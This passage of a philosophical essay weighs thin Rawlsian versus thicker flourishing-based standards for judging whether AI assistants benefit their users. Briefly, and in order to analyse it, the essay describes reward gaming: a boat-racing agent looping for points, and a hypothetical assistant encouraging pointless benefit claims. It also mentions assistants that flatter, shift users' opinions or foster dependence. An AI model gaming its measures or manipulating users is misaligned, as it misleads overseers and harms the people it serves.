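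Because the averages are equal, the shared adviser is worse only if misleading 1,000 people at once is more than ten times as bad as misleading 100, which it may well be. When 900 neighbours have had good advice, the 100 who were misled can see that other people live differently and seem to do better. If everyone has had the same bad advice, they have nobody to learn from. Some ways of life also need a minimum number of followers. A fishing village can survive if bad advice about city careers draws away a tenth of its young people, but not if it draws away all of them. If the harm grew with the square of the number misled, the shared adviser would do about ten times as much expected harm as the separate ones.

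A shared adviser can also make a group worse at correcting its own mistakes. In assessing democratic control of AI, Steingrüber and Baum discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a majority becomes almost certain to choose correctly as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that they judge independently. They point out that real voters almost never meet these conditions. The same mathematics applies to people who all ask one assistant. If 1,000 voters each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is nearly always right. If they all follow an assistant that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right only 60 per cent of the time.

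There are two replies. A developer who discovers a mistake can correct it for every user with one update, whereas correcting 100 mistaken human advisers would mean persuading each one separately. And a company with a billion users can put much more work into its advice. If that halved the chance of error to 5 per cent, the expected number of misled clients would fall to 50.

Serving millions of people does not by itself favour a thin standard, since developers can also get means wrong. A developer who undervalued having a say at work would undervalue it for every user. A thin standard has the advantage only if mistakes about means do less damage than mistakes about ends, as they usually do. Someone who ends up with more money than she needed can give it away, but someone whom an assistant talked out of a vocation at twenty may never get it back. Even so, the risk of making the same mistake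 for every user supports caution, and having several assistants with different outlooks, more directly than it supports counting primary goods.

### What outsiders can check

Rawls wanted citizens to be able to know how their institutions work and what justifies them. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, extends this publicity condition to AI systems that help decide who gets bail, welfare benefits or a loan. Gabriel argues that, in certain public contexts, an organisation cannot justify such a system by its private goals alone. Developers must test the system before deployment and explain in nontechnical terms how it performs, so that the public can debate it.

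One could extend the condition to claims about benefit, although Gabriel does not. An auditor can check whether an assistant correctly tells people which benefits they qualify for, and whether it does so as well in Swahili as in English. She would need a theory of flourishing and a great deal of private information to tell whether its users are flourishing.

Thin standards are not always easy to check, however. Rawls's difference principle uses a thin metric, but he would not have courts enforce it, because telling whether a society satisfies it requires a full understanding of how the economy works. He would instead put a guaranteed social minimum in the constitution, since anyone can see fairly easily whether people are getting it. He also doesn't want officials to test every policy against the difference principle. They can choose a few instruments to adjust, such as the amount of income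 exempt from tax.

Like the social minimum, an assistant's record of giving correct information about benefits is relatively easy to check. A claim that the assistant has raised its users' lifetime incomes is harder to verify, as the difference principle is, because an auditor would have to know what those users would have earned without it. Publicity therefore supports a short list of minimum standards more strongly than a running total of everyone's means.

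If outsiders can easily check a measure, a developer can also train a system to satisfy it. In the 2020 paper, Gabriel describes an AI agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. If a developer rewarded an assistant for every benefit claim that users completed, it might likewise learn to encourage pointless claims. A satisfaction score has the same weakness, so whichever standard one prefers, there is a reason to use several measures and change them from time to time.

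### What a developer can know

Rawls also objected on informational grounds to a *head tax*, a lump sum that people owe according to their natural gifts rather than their earnings. Marx's slogan for a communist society, "from each according to his abilities, to each according to his needs", might seem to call for such a tax. Rawls argued that intelligence or a talent for singing is only a potential, and how far it develops depends on training and encouragement, so officials would have no fixed quantity to measure, even in theory. People would also have a strong incentive to hide their gifts, or to leave them undeveloped until after the age at which the state assessed them.

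For Rawls, the decisive objection to taxing people on what they could earn is that it restricts their liberty. Suppose officials judge that a woman could earn 100,000 a year and tax her 30,000. If she wants to teach in a village school for 25,000, her salary won't cover the tax. Under a 20 per cent income tax, she could take the job and keep 20,000.

A company that offered extra free help to the users whose lives could improve the most would have to estimate each person's potential for a good life, which is as hard to determine as a potential for singing. Once users knew the rule, a student who wanted more free tutoring would have a reason to describe herself as desperate. People also lie about their incomes to get benefits, but an official can ask for a payslip, and no similar document shows how desperate someone is. This application of the head tax argument is an inference, and it covers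 only help that a company rations.

The objection about liberty can also count against a crude thin standard. An assistant that treated unused earning power as a loss would keep urging the village teacher to take a job at a bank. A developer who accepts Rawls's reasoning should count the opportunities people have rather than the income they choose to forgo.

Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), argues that public officials have to work with averages because they know what will happen most often to most people, but not what will happen to a particular person. Legislators can be confident that compulsory seat belts will prevent more deaths than they cause, but they cannot know which drivers a belt will trap in a burning car when they would otherwise have been thrown clear. Officials' tools are also imprecise, so they have to make general rules. Goodin adds that people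 can predict such rules, plan around them, and apply them without an official present.

Goodin uses this argument to defend utilitarianism as a guide for officials, so ignorance of individuals does not by itself lead to Rawls's metric. That conclusion also requires the premise that people who do not know what others want will serve them best by giving them things that are useful for most purposes. This premise is plausible and close to Rawls's reasoning behind the veil of ignorance.

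The argument also applies better to the developer than to the assistant. Before any conversation begins, the developer must decide how strongly the assistant should urge people with chest pain to call an ambulance. Like the legislators, the developer knows only what usually happens. During a conversation, a user may describe her medical history and her fear of hospitals, and the assistant can fit its answer to both.

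### Making people easier to please

A developer who judges an assistant by users' satisfaction can raise that satisfaction by improving users' circumstances (the x in Rawls's u(x, y)) or by changing their desires and character (the y). Suppose a man is miserable because he commutes four hours a day. The assistant might help him find a job nearer home, or persuade him over several months that long journeys build character. Either would make him more satisfied, but by Rawls's index of primary goods, f(x, p), only the new job could count as an improvement.

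The second result can happen without anyone at the company intending it. If training rewards whatever raises satisfaction, it may reward changes in people as well as in their circumstances. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which people who used politically biased language models shifted their opinions and decisions. They also report that people prefer models that reinforce their existing views, and warn that labelling an answer as biased does not remove the risk. These findings concern politics, but it is a reasonable guess that assistants can also influence people's ideas about work or family.

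Rawls thought that citizens should be able to know and accept the influences in the basic structure that shape "their conception of themselves, their character and their ends". Gabriel's 2022 essay quotes this passage and suggests that the basic liberties may now have to include protection against manipulation. It also describes how measuring people can change them. For example, when a lender's system labels someone a bad risk and charges him more, he becomes more likely to default.

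A thin standard removes one motive for changing people, because persuading the commuter to love his train would not count as a benefit. An assistant can still influence people under this standard. If it answers every question about work by comparing salaries, some users will learn to think of work in terms of pay, which is Nagel's worry about primary goods applied to AI. A company that sells subscriptions will also want satisfied customers, whatever standard its researchers adopt.

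### Nobody has to use it

Steingrüber and Baum ask what would be wrong in itself with letting experts choose an AI system's values, and consider coercion the most promising answer. They add that this objection depends on four claims: that a developer can coerce users through a system's values, that this would be illegitimate, that a democratic process could make it legitimate, and that relying on experts could not. For an ordinary chat assistant, the objection seems to fail at the first claim. A state can imprison a woman who refuses to pay a third of her income in tax, but an assistant that gives her preachy career advice can do nothing if she ignores it. An assistant that refuses to write a campaign speech withholds a service, as a print shop might. The first claim is more plausible when a court relies on an algorithm to decide who gets bail, because the court can keep people in jail.

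Users can also leave. Rawls does not require churches to elect their bishops, and he stresses that members are always free to give up their faith. But leaving helps only if the alternatives are different. If rival companies train their models on much the same text and copy one another's rules, a user can switch assistants without escaping a mistake they all share. An employee whose firm allows only one assistant cannot switch at work. Someone who has confided in an assistant about an illness for three years would have to start again with another. Steingrüber and Baum recommend safeguards against monopoly alongside expert and public involvement. The case for treating an assistant as an institution seems stronger when users have fewer alternatives.

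Private owners may be entitled to use a thicker standard. A church could commission an assistant and judge it by whether users grow in faith, and this would be no more unjust than running a religious school. Fisher and colleagues count the free speech rights of private companies among the reasons against insisting on political neutrality. Gabriel's argument about public contexts depends on what a system does, not who owns it, so it applies to a private lender's system but would not apply to the church's assistant. If a company markets an assistant to everyone without disclosing that it builds in one view of the good life, users can complain that the company misled them. The company could answer that complaint by disclosing the view, without adopting a thin standard.

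### Is an assistant part of the basic structure?

Rawls's principles apply directly only to the basic structure of society. Rawls writes that churches, universities, firms and families must respect everyone's rights as citizens but need not run their internal affairs by the difference principle. He thinks it would hardly be sensible to make parents treat their children according to political principles. Each kind of association needs its own conception of justice, based on its nature and role. If an AI company is an association like these, Rawls's metric of primary goods does not automatically apply to what it does for its customers.

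G. A. Cohen attacked this boundary in the 1990s. A surgeon, for example, might like her work and be able to live well on 80,000 a year, but agree to work long hours only for 150,000. The difference principle allows the higher salary if her extra hours benefit the worst off. Cohen objects that the inequality is necessary only because she insists on it, and that she would not demand the extra 70,000 if she really believed that inequalities must help the worst off.

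Rawls's defenders answer that the principle governs the basic structure, not individual choices within it. Cohen asks what makes something part of that structure. If only legally coercive institutions count, Rawls has left out sexist habits within families, which can affect people's lives as deeply as laws do. If anything with such deep effects counts, justice must also govern the everyday choices that make up those habits. An article in New Left Review replies on Rawls's behalf that society as a whole is a special case because it is a closed system whose basic arrangements nobody can escape. It adds that Cohen concedes that people can act against the morality they grew up with.

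Gabriel (2022) argues that some AI systems now belong to the basic structure, on two grounds. The first is background justice. Many separate transactions, each fair in itself, can add up to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing, and algorithms for credit, insurance and welfare now affect how this happens. The second is that such systems deeply and pervasively affect people's life chances. Gabriel's examples include parole, public housing and job search engines. A general chat assistant is a harder case, but a similar argument is possible. An assistant might advise applicants from poor districts to ask for 1,000 less in annual salary. Each applicant could ignore the advice, but if a million followed it, they would together lose a billion a year.

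Whether an AI assistant belongs to the basic structure depends on why that structure matters. If it matters because it coerces people or because they cannot leave it, most assistants fall outside it. If it matters because of its impact, belonging is a matter of degree. An assistant that people use for recipes is outside, while one through which most of a country applies for jobs, university places and medical care may be inside. On Cohen's view, developers have duties of justice either way, but they cannot then take Rawls's metric for granted, because Cohen rejected it. The case for a thin standard therefore needs Rawls's reasons for the metric as well as Cohen's broader view of who has duties of justice.

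It is also unclear which people the principles would cover. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, distinguishes the scope of justice (who owes justice to whom) from its site (which things the principles govern). Rawls limited the scope to members of a single society, but a popular assistant has users in many. Even a developer who accepted the difference principle would therefore have to decide whether to look for the worst-off group in its home country or in the world.

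It seems best to treat an ordinary assistant as a large association, and to apply the stricter principles only when a state adopts it or people can no longer do without it. This weakens any argument that depends on calling the assistant an "institution". It has less effect on the arguments from shared error and influence, which depend on how many people use the system and how it affects them.

### Neutrality by degrees

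Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality in AI is impossible, both in theory and in practice. Neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderation is a political position too. Staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can reliably predict a policy's consequences or know a decision-maker's intentions, so nobody can confirm that a system is neutral. In practice, training data and the people who rate a model's answers are biased, and a model that is balanced on average may still sometimes give a slanted answer.

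Not all of these arguments threaten a thin standard. Rawls claimed neutrality only between the conceptions of the good that tolerant people can hold, not about tolerance itself. The point about silence counts against neutrality of effect, which Rawls had already given up. Neutrality of justification is easier to check, because outsiders can read a developer's reasons if the developer publishes them. The practical difficulties are more serious. A company may have neutral reasons for its standard and still train a system that nudges people towards one way of life.

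Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for approximations, and propose eight. They judge each by whether it gives people useful information, avoids harm, is easy to interpret, treats viewpoints impartially and leaves users in control.

| Approximation | What it involves | Criteria it meets, according to Fisher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Safety, clarity, fairness |
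| Avoidance | Giving related facts without a direct answer | Utility, safety, fairness |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Utility, fairness, user agency |
| Output transparency | Labelling the bias of an answer | Utility, clarity, user agency |
| Uniform neutrality | Giving much the same answer whoever asks | Utility, safety, clarity, fairness |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching the system's leaning to the user's | Utility, clarity, user agency |
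| System transparency | Describing the bias of the whole system | Utility, clarity, user agency |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having systems with different leanings | Utility, fairness, user agency |

The ratings are matters of judgment, and even the cautious options can go wrong. If an assistant is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and replies only that the current share is 30 per cent, it may seem to endorse that figure. Refusing to answer may keep members of a minority from learning their rights.

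Fisher and colleagues write about political viewpoints, but their table shows a choice that a developer also faces when deciding what counts as help. Uniform neutrality treats people without regard to who they are, as a good public office does, and falls short only on user agency. Reflective neutrality gives users more control but is somewhat less safe and impartial.

### When the assistant knows the user

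Two people ask an assistant about a job in another city that pays 20 per cent more. One is saving for a boat. The other has told the assistant that she looks after her mother and has sung in the same church choir for thirty years. The assistant can take account of the choir, which no ministry could do, so Goodin's argument from ignorance loses most of its force within a conversation. It still applies to the defaults that a developer sets in advance.

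Knowing more about people does not always reveal what they value. Gabriel's 2020 paper describes a problem that AI researchers call degeneracy, in which many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour the best choice. If the singer has turned down three jobs elsewhere, she may love her choir, dread moving, or believe she would fail. Learning that she had refused a fourth would not show which is true. Behaviour also reveals little about choices people have never faced, and it may reflect adapted preferences. It helps that the assistant can ask her, but where a company rations help by need, asking gives people the incentive to exaggerate that Rawls saw in the head tax.

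Personalisation also answers much of the worry about legitimacy. If the assistant helps the singer and the sailor each according to their own view of the good, it doesn't impose anyone else's view on them. The worry remains when users' interests conflict, as the landlord's and the tenant's do, or when the company has to decide whose problems to fix first. One person's view of the good can't settle these questions for another, and a thin standard is still the most promising common measure.

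Tailoring reduces shared error but does not eliminate it, because one model does all the tailoring. If the model tends to mistake loyalty for a lack of confidence, it will push many different people towards leaving home, with advice that seems meant for each of them alone. Suppose that four in five of the 1,000 clients notice the mistake and correct it. There is then a one in ten chance that the shared adviser misleads 200 people, so it misleads 20 on average instead of 100. That is a large improvement, but those 200 may find it harder to discover that others got the same advice.

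Public checking becomes more difficult if the assistant measures each user by a different standard, because an auditor cannot easily compare the singer's progress with the sailor's. She can send in test questions from invented users with different beliefs and check whether the answers are equally careful. But to compare real users, she still needs facts that mean roughly the same thing in every life, such as whether someone got the benefit they were entitled to.

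Influence is the one concern that personalisation makes worse, because a system that knows what motivates a person can influence her more easily. Suppose that after a year of conversations with an assistant, the singer has left the choir, moved away and come to care mainly about promotion. The year is a success by a standard based on her current aims, and also by a thin standard, since her income has risen by 20 per cent. To tell whether the assistant helped her or merely changed her aims, someone would have to examine how it changed her mind, because her salary and satisfaction don't show that.

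## The case for a thicker standard chosen with each user

Defenders of a thicker standard think that a measure must include the singer's choir and her mother to show whether the assistant helped her. They want the assistant to find out what kind of life she is trying to lead, and they would judge it by how well it helps her lead that life.

### Why avoiding harm is not enough

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of this position in *Positive Alignment*. They work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, but write for themselves rather than their employers. They argue that most research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values, tries only to stop systems from doing harm. They want to add *positive alignment*, which means building systems that stay safe and cooperative and actively support human and ecological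 flourishing.

Laukkonen and colleagues compare the AI field to psychology, which concentrated on disorders for most of the twentieth century. Psychologists became good at diagnosing illness, but they could not use their measures to determine what a good life was. Positive psychology developed to fill this gap, and some studies suggest that its methods also reduce psychiatric symptoms. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly hope that an AI system that aims at people's good might also avoid faults, such as flattery, that developers now have to fix one at a time.

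Proponents of a thicker standard find several faults in harm avoidance. It sets only a minimum, so a system can obey every safety rule and still serve people badly over the years. Training on users' preferences does not fix this, because people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to understanding. Safety rules also contain unstated values. For example, a model will refuse to help build a bomb but may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently. And as systems act in more kinds of situations, developers cannot list every harm in advance.

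These are good reasons to want more than harm avoidance, but a thin standard already requires more than that. An assistant that recovers a tenant's deposit has done her some good, and we can see this without a theory of flourishing. The point about flattery is an objection to measuring satisfaction, which Rawls also rejected. To show that a thin standard is inadequate, its critics need cases in which people's means grow and their lives get worse.

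### When people have more and live worse

Suppose Frank, an electrician who lives alone, starts using an AI assistant for his accounts, his letters to customers and company in the evenings. Two years later he earns 4,000 more a year and has six more free hours a week. He spends most of those hours talking to the assistant, and he has stopped going to the Thursday pub quiz. He can no longer write a difficult letter without help, and he says his days feel pointless. Anyone who looked only at his income and free time would conclude the assistant had done him a lot of good.

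A thin standard can deal with his dependence. Being able to write a letter is useful for almost any plan of life, so the standard can count the skill as a means and its loss as a harm. Laukkonen and colleagues want studies that follow users long enough to see whether an AI agent helps them grow or makes them dependent. One measure they discuss gives an agent credit when it helps someone finish a task and also builds the skills to do it alone, or supervise it expertly, later on. A follower of Rawls could adopt this measure for the skills that matter most. Applying it to every task would be a nuisance, since most people who want help with a tax return do not want to learn accounting.

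Loneliness is harder to capture with a list of capabilities. Nussbaum's list includes affiliation, but the quiz still takes place every Thursday and Frank could still go, so like the rich man who fasts, he has an opportunity he isn't using. He may have lost nothing if he chose solitude, but something has gone wrong if he drifted into it because the assistant was always easier company than his friends. His opportunities are the same in both cases, so to tell the cases apart, someone has to know what Frank wants from his evenings.

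No list of means covers Frank's feeling that his days are pointless. Rawls's social bases of self-respect come closest, but Frank's fellow citizens can treat him as an equal without giving him anything he cares about. Rawls would not see this as a failure of his measure, since he expected people to look for meaning in their families, churches and friendships. The best reply for a thicker standard is that Frank now spends his evenings with the assistant instead of with family or friends. A product that has replaced some of his friends has less justification than a ministry for leaving his loneliness to them.

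Developers do not yet have good ways to notice a case like Frank's. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, tests such as the Flourishing AI Benchmark mostly grade answers to single questions, so they cannot show what happens to someone over two years. The researchers propose long studies of mood, loneliness, independence, skill and resilience. Because such studies are slow, the researchers also suggest short-term signs, such as whether a user feels more competent and more connected to others. Someone would still have to check that these signs predict how people's lives go, since Frank might well feel connected after a pleasant evening with the assistant.

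### What it means for users to author the standard

*Positive Alignment* adds a fourth account of a good life, virtue and the exercise of human capacities, to the accounts based on pleasure, satisfied desires and objective goods. It doesn't choose between the four, and it stresses how they support one another. Virtues help people reach worthwhile goals, for instance, and reaching those goals brings satisfaction and happiness. That is often true, but Frank may be happier with the assistant than he ever was at the quiz, and then someone has to decide whether his happiness matters more than the other elements of a good life.

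Laukkonen and colleagues say that individuals and communities should keep the power to choose what a system aims at, which they call *user-authored* flourishing. One person may want a system that simply follows instructions, while another may want one that holds her to her long-term plans or to an ethical code. They distinguish *consented guidance*, in which people authorise a system to align their actions with their own higher goals, from *technocratic imposition*, in which somebody else sets the goals. If Frank tells the assistant to stop chatting at seven on Thursdays so that he will go out, he is using it to pursue a goal he chose. If the company introduced the same cut-off because it had decided that quizzes were good for him, he could reasonably object.

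In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual ways of representing a user's goals are too crude for an assistant that follows them. Economists and AI developers often model people by a ranking of outcomes. If a woman puts her career ahead of her relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or is giving in to pressure from her parents. The ranking also can't easily show that she values her health in order to be there for her children. Economists have tried to repair the method by discounting choices that people make while addicted or badly informed, but they can't determine from the ranking itself what counts as addiction or as enough information.

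Written principles have a different weakness. Developers can include reasons in a text, but a text has no set structure for what counts as a value or how one value supports another. *Full-Stack Alignment* mentions automated moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs, and rule books that developers must keep patching because vague principles fail in new situations.

Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which give values a definite structure, including the reasons behind them. In one of their examples, a user asks about health and the assistant works out that she means vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. It might then suggest a dance class instead of a strict diet she would have hated. "Thick" here means that the models constrain what form a value can take, much as grammar constrains the form of a sentence, while leaving people free to decide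 which values to hold. A developer could therefore use the same model to serve both a hermit and a politician.

The grammar is not completely open, though, because Edelman and colleagues want their models to separate what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, from fads, passing tastes and addictions. Whoever builds the model has to decide which of these explains Frank's long evenings. Rawls allowed that counting blades of grass could be a man's good, but a model based on what most people recognise would probably class it as a compulsion. Edelman and colleagues hope to make these distinctions using philosophical accounts of how people come to endorse a change in their values, which would at least rely on the person's own judgement. They also admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

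The second argument is that information about what a person wants is lost at each step between the person and the market. A social media user wants meaningful connection, which the recommender system measures as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. *Full-Stack Alignment* therefore calls for changing institutions along with the AI. Even an assistant that understands Frank's values very well may belong to a company that earns more when he stays home and talks to the assistant.

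### Advisers that remember who you wanted to be

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest designing AI memory to separate a user's impulsive requests from their long-term projects and considered values, and to give priority to the latter. They also want models trained on very long interactions, so that the models learn to help people clarify their values and revisit important decisions and, when necessary, to resist short-term preferences that conflict with the user's stated goals. They cite Joel Lehman's idea of "machine love", in which an AI helps a person pursue their highest aspirations.

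Suppose a man asks his assistant in January to make sure he works on his novel every evening. In June he says he would rather play football with his eight-year-old daughter. He may be giving in to weakness, or he may have sensibly changed his plan because she will not be young for long. The assistant could not tell which from its records. If it always held him to the January plan, it would work against one of Rawls's two moral powers, the capacity to revise a conception of the good. It could instead remind him once, ask whether the plan has changed, and accept his answer.

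Nudges raised much the same difficulty before modern AI. A nudge steers people by slightly changing how a choice is presented, without removing any option. For example, an employer might enroll employees in a pension unless they opt out. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) treats the debate about nudges as a smaller version of the debate about relying on AI agents, with problems that are easier to diagnose.

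### Sunstein's liberal AI

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, thinks AI can help people choose well while leaving them free to choose. His *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026) describes three responses to evidence that people often choose irrationally. Coercive paternalists favour mandates and bans, libertarian paternalists favour nudges, and antipaternalists resist both. *Liberal AI* (2026) extends libertarian paternalism to *Choice Engines*, Sunstein's term for AI systems that give people personalised help with decisions. These systems would make up for missing information and for behavioural biases that lead people to harm their future selves. He calls such harms *internalities*. Choice Engines could also take account of harm to others. Sunstein insists on a high degree of free choice because consumers care about different things.

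Whether this is a thin standard depends on what the engine corrects. Suppose a petrol car costs 20,000 to buy and 2,000 a year to run, while an electric one costs 24,000 and 1,000 a year. Over eight years, the totals are:

- petrol: 20,000 + 8 × 2,000 = 36,000
- electric: 24,000 + 8 × 1,000 = 32,000

An engine that shows these totals to a buyer who has looked only at the price tags gives her information that is useful whatever she wants from life. Suppose she has seen the totals and still wants the petrol car, because she would like to spend the extra 4,000 this summer on a holiday with a dying friend. An engine could treat this as a bias towards the present and rank the electric car first. She could still scroll down, but the ranking would rest on a judgment about how she should weigh this summer against the next eight years.

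*Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein from the Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists, presses this point. Sunstein's Choice Engines steer people towards what they would choose with adequate information and no biases, so the engine has to decide what counts as a bias. The user thinks she is getting closer to what she really wants, but she may be getting closer to the engine's model of her. Sunstein's proposal therefore uses a thin standard when people lack facts. When it corrects how they weigh the facts, it relies on a version of the informed-desire theory of well-being, and how far it respects the user depends on its account of her biases.

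The essay's other objection would apply even if the engine were always right. Sunstein reads John Stuart Mill as defending free choice because people know their own circumstances best, and AI may come to know those circumstances better than they do. But Mill also held that people develop perception and judgment only by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. Suppose a woman picks the better of two options 70 per cent of the time on her own, and an engine picks it 85 per cent of the time, so she sensibly defers to it. If her own accuracy falls by two percentage points each year she defers, after ten years she would be right only half the time without the engine. Giving it up would then lower her accuracy by 35 points instead of 15, but a record of outcomes would not show this loss, because 85 per cent of her decisions would have been right throughout.

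How fast judgment decays in practice is uncertain. The Cosmos Institute cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice assignments and 17 per cent lower on exams taken without it. This is a reason to worry about learning, but choosing a car is not much like studying for an exam. People have always left some decisions to doctors and well-informed friends, often to save their attention for decisions they care about more. The objection is stronger against an engine that weighs the considerations for its user than against one that lays them out for her to weigh. It also supports a thick standard less than it seems to, because good judgment is useful for nearly any aim, so a thin standard could count it as a means.

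Both sides worry about manipulation. Sunstein accepts that ill-informed or self-interested people might use Choice Engines to exploit the biases the engines are supposed to correct, and he calls for legal safeguards. He had already given the same warning in *Brave New World?* (2024). The Cosmos Institute adds that people who have spent years deferring to a good engine are the least likely to notice when it stops serving them. A law against deception would help with false claims about running costs, but it would help less with an adviser that tells no lies and mentions some considerations more often than others. An adviser with a thick standard has more chances to do this because it talks to people about what they should care about.

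### Who decides what flourishing is?

Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge, as an objection to their own view, that a system designed to promote flourishing can contain hidden beliefs about how to live and push users towards a narrow set of values while calling this kindness. They leave open when an assistant may resist what a user says she wants for her longer-term good, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define that good. They also admit that any call for alignment comes from a particular cultural perspective, and that many people will find the result unhelpful or even harmful.

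Their remedy is *polycentric governance*, in which many legitimate centres of oversight share authority. A developer would train a base model on broad values, and other organisations would adapt it. An online community might set its own norms for AI agents that take part, and a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Governments could license private auditors to check whether a model upholds the values its provider advertises. People who disliked a community's rules could leave and start a variant. They think safety efforts might still succeed under some central control but positive alignment could not, because knowledge of what makes particular lives go well is spread among the people living them.

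A few experiments point in this direction. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 people draft principles for a model. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, the resulting model showed less social bias and performed equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some of its rules where the public disagreed with them, but it rejected other proposals, including custom political content, because of the risks. Both companies kept the final decision for themselves and used the public only as advisers, which falls well short of many independent centres.

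Competition between providers would help adults who know what they want. It may not help children, as in the case of the homeschooling package, where the parent chooses the standard and the child lives with it. A market in AI tutors would need a condition like the one Rawls set for religious sects, that children learn they are free to leave, and a central authority would have to enforce it. A community-authored standard also differs from a user-authored one, because a community can write a standard that some of its members would never have chosen.

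The base model must also have some values of its own. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest anchoring it to things that matter in many cultures, such as bodily and psychological safety and the ability to form relationships, exercise agency, make sense of one's life and take part in a moral community. These are close to Nussbaum's list of capabilities. Laukkonen and colleagues, who make the most prominent case for a thick standard, therefore start with a fairly thin one and leave most of the detail to the people who will live by it.

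### Thin by default, thick on request

This suggests a compromise with two levels. An assistant would apply thin defaults to everyone, giving people accurate information, protecting their safety, telling them about their rights and options, and helping them keep the skills they need. It would work towards a particular idea of a good life only when a user supplied one. The developer would still use the thin measure to compare users or share out scarce help, so a user would not get a larger share for being more devoted to her idea of a good life.

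The compromise largely answers the charge of hidden paternalism, since a user who has stated an aim knows what it is and can change it. It is also consistent with most of the reasons for a thin standard that rest on a company's resemblance to an institution, because those reasons concern what the company does to people who have not asked for guidance. It weakens the complaint that primary goods favour individualists, because a villager who wants to keep the holy days with her neighbours can tell the assistant so.

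Its main weakness is that the people who most need thick help may not ask for it. Suppose 100 of an assistant's users are lonely in the way Frank is. If only 5 of them ever set an aim, the other 95 get the thin default, and the assistant carries on doing their accounts and keeping them company. Nudge theory itself predicts that most people will stay with whatever default they get. After about a month, the assistant could ask every user whether there is anything in their lives they would like it to support or stay out of. If 40 of the lonely users answered, eight times as many would get help that fits them. Raising the subject would influence some people, but they would give their own answers.

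Developers would also have to settle what counts as supplying an aim. If Frank says he misses his friends, the assistant can work from his own words. If it infers from two years of conversations that he is lonely, it may be mistaking a quiet man for an unhappy one. The assistant therefore needs his agreement before acting on an inferred aim, because otherwise the second level would bring back the hidden guidance that the first was meant to exclude.

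### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Neither of the two leading developers follows this division exactly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and warns that the models may not always live up to it. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises its explanation of the five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

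| Developer | What the passage asks for | Thin or thick? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Respecting a user's right to make decisions within their own life | Thin: it protects the decision whatever the user decides |
| Anthropic | By default, keeping personal opinions on contested political topics private | Thin: it avoids taking sides |
| Anthropic | Allowing reliance that a person would endorse on reflection | Thick, by the user's own standard |
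| Anthropic | Giving weight to long-term flourishing, encouraging genuine connection and supporting growth | Thick, by a standard the company supplies |
| OpenAI | Strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Thin, and close to a capability |
| OpenAI | Helping people pursue what matters to them | Thick, by the user's own standard |
| OpenAI | Attending to people's circumstances and following relevant social and professional norms | Depends on the norms |

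The clearest departure from the two-level proposal is Anthropic's concern for flourishing, which applies whether or not a user has asked for it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to serve people's long-term well-being without being paternalistic or imposing its own idea of their good. Claude may draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom", in which, they say, flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation are often considered corrosive. If Frank relied on Claude for emotional support, they would want Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about his having other sources of support. This would probably serve him better than a thin default. But people disagree about isolation, and there is a long tradition of hermits who value it.

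The constitution also acknowledges that it is difficult to decide how much latitude to give users, because their well-being has to be weighed against their autonomy. OpenAI's summary puts more emphasis on the user's intent, and a new part of the Spec explains how the model should use conversations and memories to understand that intent. But strengthening people's ability to act for themselves can conflict with giving them what they ask for, as it does whenever Frank wants a letter written. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judges the new version similar in philosophy to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

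### A nurse who wants to give up her salary

Ruth is a 45-year-old nurse who earns 45,000 a year and has saved 80,000. She asks an assistant to help her leave her job and join a contemplative order. The order will house and feed her, and she can leave at any time in the first five years. After five years, she will take final vows and give away everything she owns.

An assistant guided crudely by primary goods would notice that Ruth's income was about to fall to nothing and try to talk her out of joining. Rawls would not have wanted this, because liberty of conscience and freedom of association are primary goods too, and he held that nobody has to keep wealth they do not want. A more faithful version would tell Ruth that she has every right to join and that the state will not stop her leaving, even after her vows. It would explain what happens to her pension and help her resign properly. It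 would have no answer if she asked whether a life of prayer was worth the sacrifice.

An assistant guided by capabilities would pay more attention to whether Ruth could return to her old life. As long as she could go back to nursing, her poverty would be like the rich man's fast. If at 60 she had no savings and no licence to practise, she would be poor whether she still wanted to be or not. So the assistant would advise her to keep her registration up to date for the first five years, and to get in writing the order's promises about medical care and support for members who leave. It might also suggest holding back 20,000 when she takes her vows. This is sensible for most people, but Ruth may believe that the whole point of the vow is to give up the option of returning.

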